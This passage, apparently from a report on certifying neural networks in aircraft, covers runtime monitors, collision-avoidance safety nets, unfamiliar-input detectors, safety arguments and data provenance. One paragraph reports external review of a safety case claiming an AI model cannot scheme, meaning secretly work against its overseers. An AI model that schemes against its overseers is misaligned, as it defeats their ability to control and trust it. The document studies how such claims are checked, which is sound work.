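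If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding usually matters only when the output is very close to a limit. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than necessary and showing that the errors are smaller than the margin. The competition's organisers have the same problem with counterexamples. If an output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they give full points to the program that found the counterexample but do not let it overturn another program's proof.

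Aircraft makers have an advantage here because they control the computer. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds on sums remain valid if the order of additions that gives the extreme result is known. A maker that fixes the order of operations knows this, but parallel processors may change the order from one run to the next. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses whole numbers with a fixed scale, is another option because its rounding errors have a known limit.

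### The region nobody can write down

Engineers can describe the input region for a collision avoidance property with a few ranges of distance, angle and speed. For a runway detector, they would need a region that contains every image with a runway and no others. Nobody knows how to write such a region as limits on pixel values, and a program that could decide whether any image belongs to it would be a perfect runway detector.

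Researchers usually prove a much narrower claim, that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. In the transformer benchmark, each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and each number may change by up to 1 part in 255. Even if only whole brightness levels are allowed, this region contains roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, far more than anyone could test. But they all look the same to a person, and a proof about them does not extend to a photograph of the same runway taken a second later. Such proofs address one of Cofer's three concerns, small disturbances near a known example, but do not cover what happens between examples or at the edge of the ODD.

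Another benchmark in the competition covers camera movements instead of changes in brightness. Its designers calculate which pixel values can result when a camera moves or turns slightly in a room. The winner settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

A more ambitious approach adds a second network that generates images. In the taxiing benchmark, the generator takes in the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. It produces a camera image, from which the controller calculates a steering command. Engineers can join the two networks and prove properties over ranges of only four numbers. These properties are much closer to a useful requirement, such as steering towards the centreline from anywhere on the taxiway. The main weakness is that a proof covers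 only images the generator can produce. If it never produces images with wet pavement or a low sun, the proof does not apply to those conditions. The developers also have to show by other means that real camera images resemble the generated ones.

### Runtime monitors and ASTM F3269

A developer who uses a monitor has to describe only the limits within which the aircraft is safe, not every correct answer. In 2017 ASTM International published F3269, a standard for this arrangement, which it calls run-time assurance. It revised the standard in 2021. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit, and if so a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function. Developers assure the monitor, switch and recovery function by conventional methods, to the level that the hazard requires.

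As an example, suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, and the wheels leave the pavement if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline. The monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, and the fallback is to brake. The engineers have to choose how far the aircraft may stray before the monitor intervenes. They assume that the position may be wrong by 1.5 metres and that the aircraft drifts sideways at no more than 1 metre per second. If the system takes half a second to react, the aircraft drifts another 0.5 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 5 seconds, during which the aircraft drifts 2.5 metres. The monitor must therefore intervene at

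8 − 1.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 3.5 metres

If these assumptions hold, the aircraft stays on the pavement even when the network steers as badly as they allow. The safety case then depends on the navigation receiver, a short program and the brakes, all of which engineers know how to certify.

A good monitor also has to let the network operate without intervention most of the time. If normal steering often strays 4 metres from the centreline, the monitor will keep stopping the aircraft unnecessarily, possibly in the path of others. To prevent this, the engineers could slow the aircraft down or buy a better receiver. They also need a fallback that is always available and safe. On a taxiway the aircraft can stop, but in the air it needs something like a conventional autopilot that can climb away, with enough height and fuel to do so.

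It is less clear how much certification credit a network should receive for having a monitor. F3269 is meant for functions that developers cannot fully assure, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the surrounding system alone cannot lower a learned component's assurance level. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risks of learned components, and recommends new standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

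### Safety nets for collision avoidance

For some functions, developers can find all of a network's mistakes before the aircraft flies. For the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems, which includes ACAS Xu, developers calculate the best advice for each of a very large number of situations and store it in a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced version of the horizontal table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Developers therefore want to replace the table with networks, which they can check against the table's right answer for every situation in it.

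*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a way to guard networks that replace a lookup table. The developers train the networks on the whole table, without holding back a test set, because the networks only have to memorise it. They then run the networks on every entry and store each situation that a network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a smaller table called the safety net. In flight, a check module looks for the current situation in the safety net first. If it finds the situation there, it uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's. The combined system then agrees with the original table on every entry, however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger safety net.

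The paper tests this on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. Each is split into separate networks, for example according to the system's previous advice.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
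| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| A plain list of all the answers, at one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The last row is not from the paper but follows from the number of situations. The paper compares its totals with the 4 gigabytes for ACAS X and reports large savings, but its simplified systems cover far fewer situations. Each answer is one of a handful of manoeuvres, so it fits in one byte, and its position in the list identifies the situation. For both systems, a plain list with no neural network would therefore take less space than the networks and the safety net together. The paper estimates that a more compact format would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB, a real but modest saving. The real systems have up to 10,000 times more situations per network, and compression could save much more space there, but the networks would also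 have much more to learn.

The guarantee of correct answers also covers only the situations in the table, and the system rounds every real encounter to the nearest of these. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, on average 9 degrees apart, so a real bearing can be about 4.5 degrees from the nearest one. The original systems blend the values of neighbouring entries instead of rounding. In 2021, Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net, for ACAS Xu, that used proofs to cover the situations between table entries. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes, each covering a continuous range of situations. Verifiers including Reluplex checked whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, and any box they could not confirm went into the safety net.

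With either version, the system can only be as good as its table of right answers. The table must also be complete, and nobody has a complete one for camera images.

### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Without such a table, a monitor can check whether the current image resembles the training data. Supporters argue that measured performance applies only to the kinds of input the developers tested. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, calls such a check essential for guaranteeing performance on new data.

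These monitors calculate a score for each image, such as the network's confidence or the distance between its internal activity and the activity that the training images produced. They raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more familiar ones.

Liang, Li and Srikant measured this trade-off in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). Their network classified photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images came from a different collection. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5 per cent of familiar images. A monitor based on the network's confidence then missed 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar images, while their improved version missed 4.3 per cent.

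Even the improved monitor would be hard to use in an aircraft. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images are unfamiliar. It would catch about 96 of them but also raise 495 false alarms, so about five alarms in six would be false. With a camera that takes ten images a second, a false alarm would occur about every two seconds. The monitor could wait for several alarms in a row, but successive images are so similar that a false alarm on one often recurs on the next, and waiting delays the response to a real problem.

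A monitor can also accept some unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues studied models that estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. A monitor that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers.

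More importantly, a network can fail on an input that is not unusual. The two-unit network fails at 12 metres left, although its training data had examples on both sides of that position. A monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was within the range of the training data would accept that position. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues' coverage experiment, described earlier, supports this view, because inputs that caused errors in their language models produced hardly more unusual activity than harmless ones. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can help keep a network inside its ODD, but it leaves the error rate on familiar inputs largely unchanged.

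### Whether a monitor can guard perception

The taxiway monitor works because satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position without looking at the taxiway. Critics object that this approach does not work for perception in general. To check whether the network has missed a runway or a person, the monitor would have to find the runway or the person itself. If a simple program could do that reliably, nobody would need the network. If the monitor is another network, its developers have to certify it too, and it may make the same mistakes, as with the two sign readers.

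Supporters reply that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a network marks a runway in an image. The aircraft's database contains the runway's position and width, and other instruments give the aircraft's own position and height. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 3 kilometres away, should appear about 0.86 degrees wide. If the marked runway is half that width, or jumps sideways between images faster than an aircraft can move, a short conventional program can reject the network's output without doing any image recognition.

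Such physical cross-checks work best when the network outputs a detection, because the detection contains numbers to compare. If a network that looks for other aircraft detects nothing, the monitor would need another sensor, such as radar or a receiver for the other aircraft's radio signals, and many small aircraft and drones send no signals. The cross-check is also hardest to do in the situations where the network is most useful. For example, a developer may want a camera to find the runway because satellite navigation can fail, but satellite navigation is one of the monitor's main references.

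Developers can also restrict what the network may do, for example by letting it add a traffic warning but never cancel one from another system. If the network then misses an aircraft, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided they have not come to rely on it. The main remaining hazard is a false warning that leads to an unnecessary manoeuvre, and a monitor can limit how sharply the aircraft responds. This argument depends on a pilot or another system already doing the job adequately. It does not apply to an autonomous aircraft that has only a camera to look for traffic, because nothing else on board would detect an aircraft the network missed.

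## The view that authorities should judge a safety argument

A developer who guards a network with a monitor still has to convince an authority that the safety limits are right, that the fallback will work and that the crew will not come to rely on the network. No single proof or test report covers all of this. Some engineers therefore want developers to write out their full reasoning in a document called a safety argument, safety case or assurance case, and authorities to decide whether the reasoning holds. The argument starts with a top claim, such as "this system is acceptably safe for landing at these airports". The developer breaks this into narrower claims, explains why they are enough, and continues until evidence such as a test result can settle each one directly.

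### The case against a fixed list

A list of required activities also depends on an argument, but usually nobody has written it down, as Holloway and Graydon found with DO-178C. Decades of experience make up for this in ordinary software. Learned components have no such record, so an authority cannot tell whether the activities on a completed list were sufficient.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, accept that lists work well for mature technology, where the applicant and the authority agree on the objectives from the start and negotiate only how to meet them. A new technology has no agreed objectives, so the applicant has to propose and justify them. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, reach a similar conclusion about industrial machinery. They think ticking off requirements is not enough for an AI system, and want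 developers to show that the chosen technology is good enough for its intended use.

A safety argument can also use evidence suited to the system's function. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* works through three public aviation examples and finds that their arguments share some structure but use different strategies. For a collision avoidance network that copies a table, the argument combines proofs with a safety net. For a camera that guides landings, where no complete table exists, the argument depends much more on the quality of the training data and on detecting unfamiliar images.

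### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In aviation, this approach has produced the Overarching Properties. Specialists from industry and government, whom the FAA first brought together for a workshop, tried to reduce the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems to a very small set. They published three properties in 2019, and a product needs all of them:

- **Intent:** the written record of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including what the safety assessment and the regulations demand.
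- **Correctness:** the product is correct with respect to that written record, under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the written record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

The cockpit warning described earlier lacks intent if nobody wrote down that the flaps matter, correctness if the programmer misplaced the brackets, and innocuity if a condition left over from another aircraft sets off false alarms.

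Daw and Holloway think it is a mistake to match the properties one to one with qualities of a network, such as robustness, as people often do. How robust the network must be belongs under intent. The tests for this belong under correctness, together with a reason why they are enough. The developer then has to argue under innocuity that the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range.

The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the three properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, and the group published the properties without the criteria. Some conditions remain, such as that a safety assessment must exist and that developers must check intent as strictly as the assurance level demands. But while the properties give an authority three good questions to ask about a product, they don't define what answers are sufficient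 for approval.

### A runway-alignment system at Level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system with a function at the highest assurance level. The team came from GE companies and the FAA sponsored the work, but the report is research and carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy.

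After touchdown, the system steers the aircraft to the centre of the runway. Three cameras, one at the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The flight management system uses the three pairs of estimates to choose a correction, and the autopilot carries it out. In one version a pilot can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can.

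Paul and colleagues used a small public network that other researchers had trained on pictures of one runway in a flight simulator. Before an image reaches the network, other software crops it, turns it grey and reduces it from 32,768 pixels to 128. The other researchers had trained one network for each of four conditions and a fifth on all 179,327 training images, and Paul and colleagues chose the fifth. The table gives the loss on test images, where lower is better.

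| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on that condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

Training on all conditions clearly helped at night, where the network trained only on mornings had a loss of 103. But the chosen network's loss is still four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. The loss is hard to convert into a distance because it combines squared errors in position and angle. If it is a simple sum in metres and degrees, the typical position error at night could be as much as 4 metres. The loss is also an average, so it doesn't show the rare large errors that matter most at Level A.

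The team assessed hazards in every phase of flight and rated two failures of the combined perception units as catastrophic: losing the steering data from all three, and receiving misleading data from them. They also listed two failure conditions for the network itself. It might give wrong answers on slightly distorted images, or its inputs might change over time, for example after a camera update, so that the filter rejects them and the network produces no output. Paul and colleagues state that their lists are not exhaustive.

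Engineers cannot write a requirement for an individual weight, so the team worked backwards from the hazards. They treated any network behaviour that could contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, including the ordinary errors every network makes, and wrote a requirement against each one. The requirement for distorted images is that the training data must include all known natural variations that can affect the output. A requirement on the network would not help with ordinary errors, because the network has nothing to check its answer against. The team therefore placed that requirement on the flight management system, which must announce a failure when the three answers disagree for ten cycles in a row.

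These requirements would not yet satisfy intent. Under the system-level requirement, each unit must compute the angle, but it specifies no accuracy and omits the distance from the centreline. The team meant the requirements as examples and put the quality of the training data requirement outside the study's scope.

The argument also depends on others verifying the image-shrinking software, which discards most of what the camera recorded, and separately certifying the flight management system, either under existing standards or with the Overarching Properties. It also depends on the stakeholders being able to specify the foreseeable conditions. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an unfamiliar image for the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to test whether a data set is representative.

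Their arguments are templates, and the team did not collect the evidence to complete them for this system. An earlier project on a Level D battery monitor suggests that doing so would be hard. According to Daw and Holloway, that project established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because its data did not fully represent real use.

### One argument and its weakest point

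The table sets out the innocuity argument for the runway system, with the evidence a developer would need to complete it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the 2026 report contains |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** no behaviour of the networks can cause an unsafe landing | Claims 1 and 2 | A template for the argument |
| **1.** The developers have found every way the networks could contribute to one | A reviewed hazard assessment | A list that is not exhaustive |
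| **2.** A requirement deals with each of these ways | Claims 2a, 2b and 2c | Example requirements |
| **2a.** Slight distortions do not mislead the networks | Records of the training data, and tests on distorted images | A requirement on the training data |
| **2b.** The filter stops unfamiliar images | Tests of the filter | An open question about its design |
| **2c.** The flight management system catches wrong answers on ordinary images | Tests of the comparison, and measurements of how often the networks make the same error | A requirement to announce disagreement |

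The measurement of shared errors in 2c is the critical piece of evidence, because the top claim fails without it. If each network is dangerously wrong on 1 landing in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one landing in a billion. But suppose that on 1 landing in 10,000, lights reflected off a wet runway mislead all three networks in the same direction. Their answers agree, so the flight management system gives no warning and steers the aircraft off the runway. This happens 100,000 times more often than it would if the errors were independent, even if the comparison program has passed all its tests.

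Shared errors seem likely here because night is difficult for every version of the network, and all three cameras look at the same runway at the same time. The report also describes only one chosen network, trained on images from the right-wing camera, and no separate data for the other two cameras. If all three units used copies of that network, they would share its weaknesses.

The requirement's wording is also a problem, because if the flight management system announces a failure only when all three answers differ from each other, two networks with the same error are enough to prevent the announcement. Even a correct announcement helps little without a pilot to take over. The hazard assessment also rates the loss of all steering data as catastrophic, so the aircraft would need another way to steer.

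Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration, and a real developer could add an independent reference such as satellite navigation. Supporters of safety arguments can also point out that a reviewer can easily find this weakness, because claim 2c needs a measurement that is missing. A reviewer using a checklist that required only redundant units could have marked that item as met without noticing the gap.

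### AMLAS and reinforcement learning

The Overarching Properties don't tell a developer how to produce the evidence. A method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) gives more guidance for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and error (AMLAS-RL). Both methods have six stages.

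| Stage | What developers do in AMLAS | What changes in AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and assign safety requirements to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into terms engineers can build to, such as acceptable rates of missed and false detections | The requirements cover sequences of actions, so they overlap with those of the whole system |
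| 3. Data management | Write and justify data requirements, then produce the data sets | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the data sets |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model, log the choices and test it internally | Developers also design the reward |
| 5. Model verification | Check the model against the safety requirements | A separate team follows the verification plan from stage 3 |
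| 6. Deployment | Test the model inside the system and log erroneous behaviour | The model under test chooses actions as well as interpreting inputs |

Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, which the developers fill in with that stage's evidence. If verification shows that the model does not meet a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

The criteria for data in stage 3 of AMLAS are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Imrie and colleagues apply the same criteria to a simulator, which has to reproduce real movement accurately, cover the whole operating environment and supply inputs like those of the real sensors. The training plan provides balance by making the network explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

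Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that has enough energy for 250 time steps and must avoid an obstacle and several risky zones. The first requirement is that it reaches its destination on at least 60 per cent of missions. The second is that it spends no more than 20 time steps in the risky zones. This limit has no margin, because the hazard study had found substantial risk to the cargo from around 20 steps. The third requirement rules out hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably allows a collision on one mission in ten, but an engineer could read it in other ways. Imrie and colleagues considered all three clear enough to pass from stage 1 to stage 2 unchanged, but a careful reviewer would have sent back the second and third.

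### UL 4600 and claims about vehicles in service

UL 4600 is a US standard for automated vehicles that drive without human supervision. Locherer and colleagues explain that, like ISO/PAS 8800, it requires the developer to compile a safety argument. UL 4600 sets no numerical target for crash rates. The developer has to say what level of risk is acceptable and argue that the vehicle meets it.

A safety argument can be sound when it is approved and become false later, for example when a city introduces a new kind of scooter. Developers can therefore attach safety performance indicators to its claims. These show whether the claims are still true, whereas conventional indicators measure how well the network performs, such as the share of pedestrians it detects.

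Locherer and colleagues give the example of a network that misses a person in five successive images. Suppose the developer argues that the network misses a person in 1 image in 100 and that its misses are independent. The probability of five misses in a row is then 1 in 10 billion. At ten images a second, that should happen about once in 280,000 hours of watching people. If it happens in the first month, the claim of independence is almost certainly false, even if the overall miss rate is still 1 per cent. The developer then has to find the cause and correct the system or the safety argument, ideally before anyone is hurt.

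### Whether reviewers can judge these arguments

The developer writes the argument and wants approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may end up trying to demonstrate safety instead of finding out whether the system is safe. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because a developer who already believes that three cameras are enough will tend to look for tests in which they work.

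The usual reply is to make developers search for defeaters, which are pieces of information that cast doubt on part of the argument. In the runway argument, somebody would write "all three networks may make the same error" next to claim 2c and leave it there until a measurement resolved it. This practice seems far from universal. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial safety arguments that mentioned no defeaters. It was left with six arguments to study, including some by its own research team about small drones. Published examples are often shortened, so developers may record more doubts in their private files.

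A doubt can be recorded only if somebody thinks of it, so supporters also want independent reviewers. But reviewers differ in skill, and the work is demanding. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) says that reviewers may first have to extract the argument from the documents, and that authors tend to assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. One authority might therefore accept an argument that another would reject, whereas with a list both would at least ask the same questions. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require notified bodies to assess machine learning in safety components, and Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of bodies to do this.

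There is some evidence that outside review works. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case claiming that its AI was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that independent reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" when they judged it by the rigour needed for such a decision. They attributed these to the state of the field more than to the company. This is a single case, and it cannot show how many flaws the reviewers missed. Measuring that would require an argument with known flaws. For instance, an experimenter could give the runway argument to twenty reviewers and count how many ask about shared errors.

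Critics also object that nobody can calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent if the doubts are independent, 95 per cent if the same hidden problem lies behind all of them, and 50 per cent if at most one claim can be false. The result therefore depends on how the doubts are related, which is usually unknown.

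Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, nevertheless proposes software that combines such values automatically, since a team that releases a new model every week cannot keep rewriting documents by hand. In one example, two models that score 0.8 and 0.6 for accuracy under attack vote on an answer, and a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But both models may be right on only 40 per cent of the inputs, and if the vote is wrong whenever they disagree, the true score is 0.4.

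Daw and Holloway advise against automating arguments this early because they think applicants and authorities first have to learn from manual work what counts as sufficient reasoning for a new technology. In the meantime, an authority can reject a weak argument without a total score. It can identify the recorded doubts that, if justified, would make the top claim false, and withhold approval until the developer has answered them.

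## The view that data formats and provenance can be certified

An authority has to trust the records behind a safety argument before it can judge the argument. If a developer reports that a network found 99 per cent of runways in 10,000 test images, somebody has to establish that the images show real approaches, that nobody altered them, and that the aircraft carries the same weights the team tested. Several schemes certify data directly. Some cover its format, which sets out how a file or message is laid out and what its fields mean. Others cover provenance metadata, the records attached to data that show who or what made it, when, and how it changed.

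One argument for these schemes is that a network's behaviour comes from its data, so a mislabelled image or a corrupted weight is in effect a design error. Data is also easier to inspect than behaviour. A program can check a file against its format, or a signature against a key, and every inspector who runs the program gets the same answer, whereas two reviewers of a safety argument may disagree. The inspector doesn't need to understand the system that produced the file, which helps if that system is a network nobody can interpret. Aviation also has long experience with approved data. Airlines load a new navigation database every 28 days, and the authorities do not recertify the aircraft each time.

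### Aeronautical databases

An airliner's flight management computer navigates with a database of runways, radio beacons and routes. If a runway's position in the database is wrong, software that meets every requirement will still guide the aircraft to the wrong place. RTCA published DO-200B in 2015 for the organisations that collect, convert and pass on this data, and EUROCAE published a European counterpart, ED-76A. The FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) accepts DO-200B as a means of compliance. EUROCAE's *ED-76B* has since succeeded ED-76A.

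DO-200B treats format as one of seven quality characteristics. The table applies them to a hypothetical record of where a runway begins.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Distance from the true value | Within 1 metre of the true position |
| Resolution | The smallest difference the record can express | 0.01 seconds of arc, about 0.3 metres of latitude |
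| Assurance level | Confidence that nobody has corrupted the value | High, because a wrong position could cause a crash |
| Traceability | The value's origin and later changes | A link to the national authority's publication |
| Timeliness | Whether the value is valid when the crew uses it | Valid for the current 28-day cycle |
| Completeness | Whether anything is missing | Every runway in the region longer than 1,500 metres |
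| Format | Whether the equipment can read the record | Latitude in degrees, minutes and seconds, in an agreed position |

A record can have the right format and still be badly wrong. If a clerk types 47° 12′ 27.34″ instead of 47° 27′ 12.34″, the runway's recorded position is off by 27 kilometres, but the record still passes the format check. The check would catch only an impossible value, such as 72 minutes.

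Equipment makers usually set these requirements because they know how their equipment uses the data. According to its *Aeronautical Database Declarations*, Avidyne imposes the same format and quality requirements on its own databases and on those of outside suppliers.

Authorities examine and approve a database supplier's processes rather than checking every runway in every database. In the United States, the FAA does this with a letter of acceptance, or as part of approving a piece of equipment or an aircraft design. In the European Union, suppliers have needed a certificate since 1 January 2019. EASA's *Aeronautical Database Suppliers* distinguishes two types of supplier. A Type 1 supplier provides a database that meets the quality requirements but has not been checked for compatibility with particular equipment. A Type 2 supplier has also established that compatibility and may supply airlines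 directly.

Lufthansa Systems FlightNav's Type 1 certificate, in EASA's *Service Provision Conditions* (2025), covers navigation databases in ARINC 424, an industry format. CMC Electronics' Type 2 certificate, in EASA's *Service Provision Conditions* (2024), instead names a flight management system, the CMA-900, and lists part numbers for its hardware and software. The format or part number limits what each approval covers, but the authority's finding concerns the supplier's work. Similarly, a letter from the FAA (2023) to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions has "XML Format Database" in its subject line, and in it the FAA finds that the company meets the objectives for processing navigation data.

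EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-DAT* (2017) describes what that work involves. The supplier should take its data from authoritative sources, such as a country's aeronautical information service. If it uses another source, it has to validate the data, for example against satellite images, and take on the originator's responsibility for quality. The supplier also has to qualify its software tools. A Type 2 supplier tests samples of the database with the equipment, and the equipment's designer has to show that the quality requirements suit the equipment's function. For each release, an authorised employee signs a statement of conformity, and at least one other person must take part in the release. A general quality certificate such as ISO 9001 covers only some of this, and EASA's *Is a DAT certificate issued per organisation or per office?* explains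 that the agency still has to judge whether the processes are adequate.

An airline can then use the supplier's certificate as evidence that the database meets its quality requirements, which saves many audits. But such a certificate would not cover a neural network. EASA excludes databases that it approves as part of an aircraft's or engine's design, such as engine power settings, and a network's weights would almost certainly be part of the design too. The certificate would not cover training images either, because they never reach the aircraft.

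DO-200B is still a useful model for training data because it shows how an authority can approve a stream of changing data through the organisation that supplies it. This approach works for runway positions because a surveyor can measure them on site. It could also work for image labels, since a person can see whether the box in an image is around the runway, but nobody can check a single network weight this way.

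### Parameter data and data safety

DO-178C has its own rules for data that belongs to the design, such as the configuration tables it calls parameter data items. Developers may verify a file of this data separately from the program only if tests have shown that the program handles files that follow the defined structure and limits, and copes with files that do not. They must also verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues considered this impossible for a large network.

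The two-unit network described earlier could store its two thresholds in such a file. Suppose the format requires two numbers between 0 and 50. The faulty file, with 10 and 14, satisfies the format, and the program handles it as designed. A reviewer would still catch the mistake, because the requirement to warn beyond 10 metres on either side determines both numbers. In a network with a million weights, no requirement determines any individual weight. The reviewer can confirm that the file has the right number of weights in the right order and that nobody has changed them since the tests, but not that their values are correct.

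Data can cause accidents for many reasons unrelated to its format. In 2015 an Airbus A400M transport crashed near Seville after somebody had accidentally erased the torque calibration parameters for three of its four engines. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a British professional network, lists this accident in its *Data Safety Guidance* among incidents in which data may have been a cause. Engineers who follow the guidance make data a "first-class citizen" of safety analysis, alongside hardware and software. They establish how the system uses its data, identify what could go wrong with it, analyse the risks, and decide how to treat them. The guidance has appendices on machine learning and on AI and autonomy, but it is advice for use within existing safety processes, and following it does not lead to a certificate.

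### How two correct compilers can disagree

A team trains a network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and then has to turn it into a program for the aircraft. The file used to transfer the network from the framework to the compiler must define every operation exactly. Otherwise, two compilers can both follow it and still produce programs that give different answers.

Padding is a simple example. Suppose one layer of a runway detector slides a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 along a row of four pixels, two pixels at a time. The description specifies only that the layer adds zeros to the row so that the output is half as long as the input. The filter needs five pixels to produce two outputs, so the compiler has to add one zero, which could go at either end. The pixels are 1, 1, 9 and 9, where the 1s are dark grass and the 9s are bright runway.

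| Compiler's choice | Padded row | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on the right | 1, 1, 9, 9, 0 | −1 + 9 = **8** | −9 + 0 = **−9** |
| Zero on the left | 0, 1, 1, 9, 9 | −0 + 1 = **1** | −1 + 9 = **8** |

The strong response to the runway's edge appears in the first position with one compiler and in the second with the other. If the next layer has learned that a large number in the first position means an edge on the left, the second compiler's program will put the edge in the wrong place. Real frameworks differ in this way. TensorFlow's automatic padding puts the odd zero at the end, while PyTorch layers usually add equal padding on both sides, which here gives the same outputs as a zero on the left.

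ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a widely used format for moving networks between frameworks, resolves this ambiguity by letting the file specify either the number of zeros on each side or a rule for where the extra zero goes when the total is odd.

Converting numbers between formats can also be ambiguous. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised processor for neural networks that adds up products as 32-bit integers and reduces the totals to 8 bits. A total of 300 becomes 44 if the hardware keeps only the lowest eight bits, but 127 if it caps the total at the largest signed 8-bit integer.

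### Proving that the aircraft runs the trained network

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 requires an unambiguous description of the trained network to link training and implementation. Valot and colleagues, at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, define four levels of detail for this description, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description fixes | A question it answers |
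|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formula, with exact numbers | Does this layer take an average or a maximum? |
| 1 | The type of number, and what happens when a result is too large | What is 127 + 1 in signed 8-bit integers? |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | Which numbers does the program add first? |
| 3 | The use of registers and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Does the processor round between a multiplication and the addition that follows? |

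At level 3, the aircraft's computer gives the same outputs as the training framework, bit for bit. This takes a lot of work because the team has to control the compiler and processor in detail. At a lower level, the outputs may differ slightly, and Valot and colleagues give a method for deciding how much difference is acceptable.

Suppose a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the requirement is a mean absolute error of at most 0.50 metres on the test images. In the training framework, the error is 0.42 metres. The error on the aircraft's computer can't exceed this by more than the largest difference between the two sets of outputs:

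error on the aircraft's computer ≤ 0.42 + largest difference

The implementers therefore have 0.08 metres to spare. If they run both versions on the same images and never find a difference above 0.003 metres, the requirement still holds, and they don't have to repeat the analysis against the correct answers. If the trained network had only just met the requirement, they would need an exact copy.

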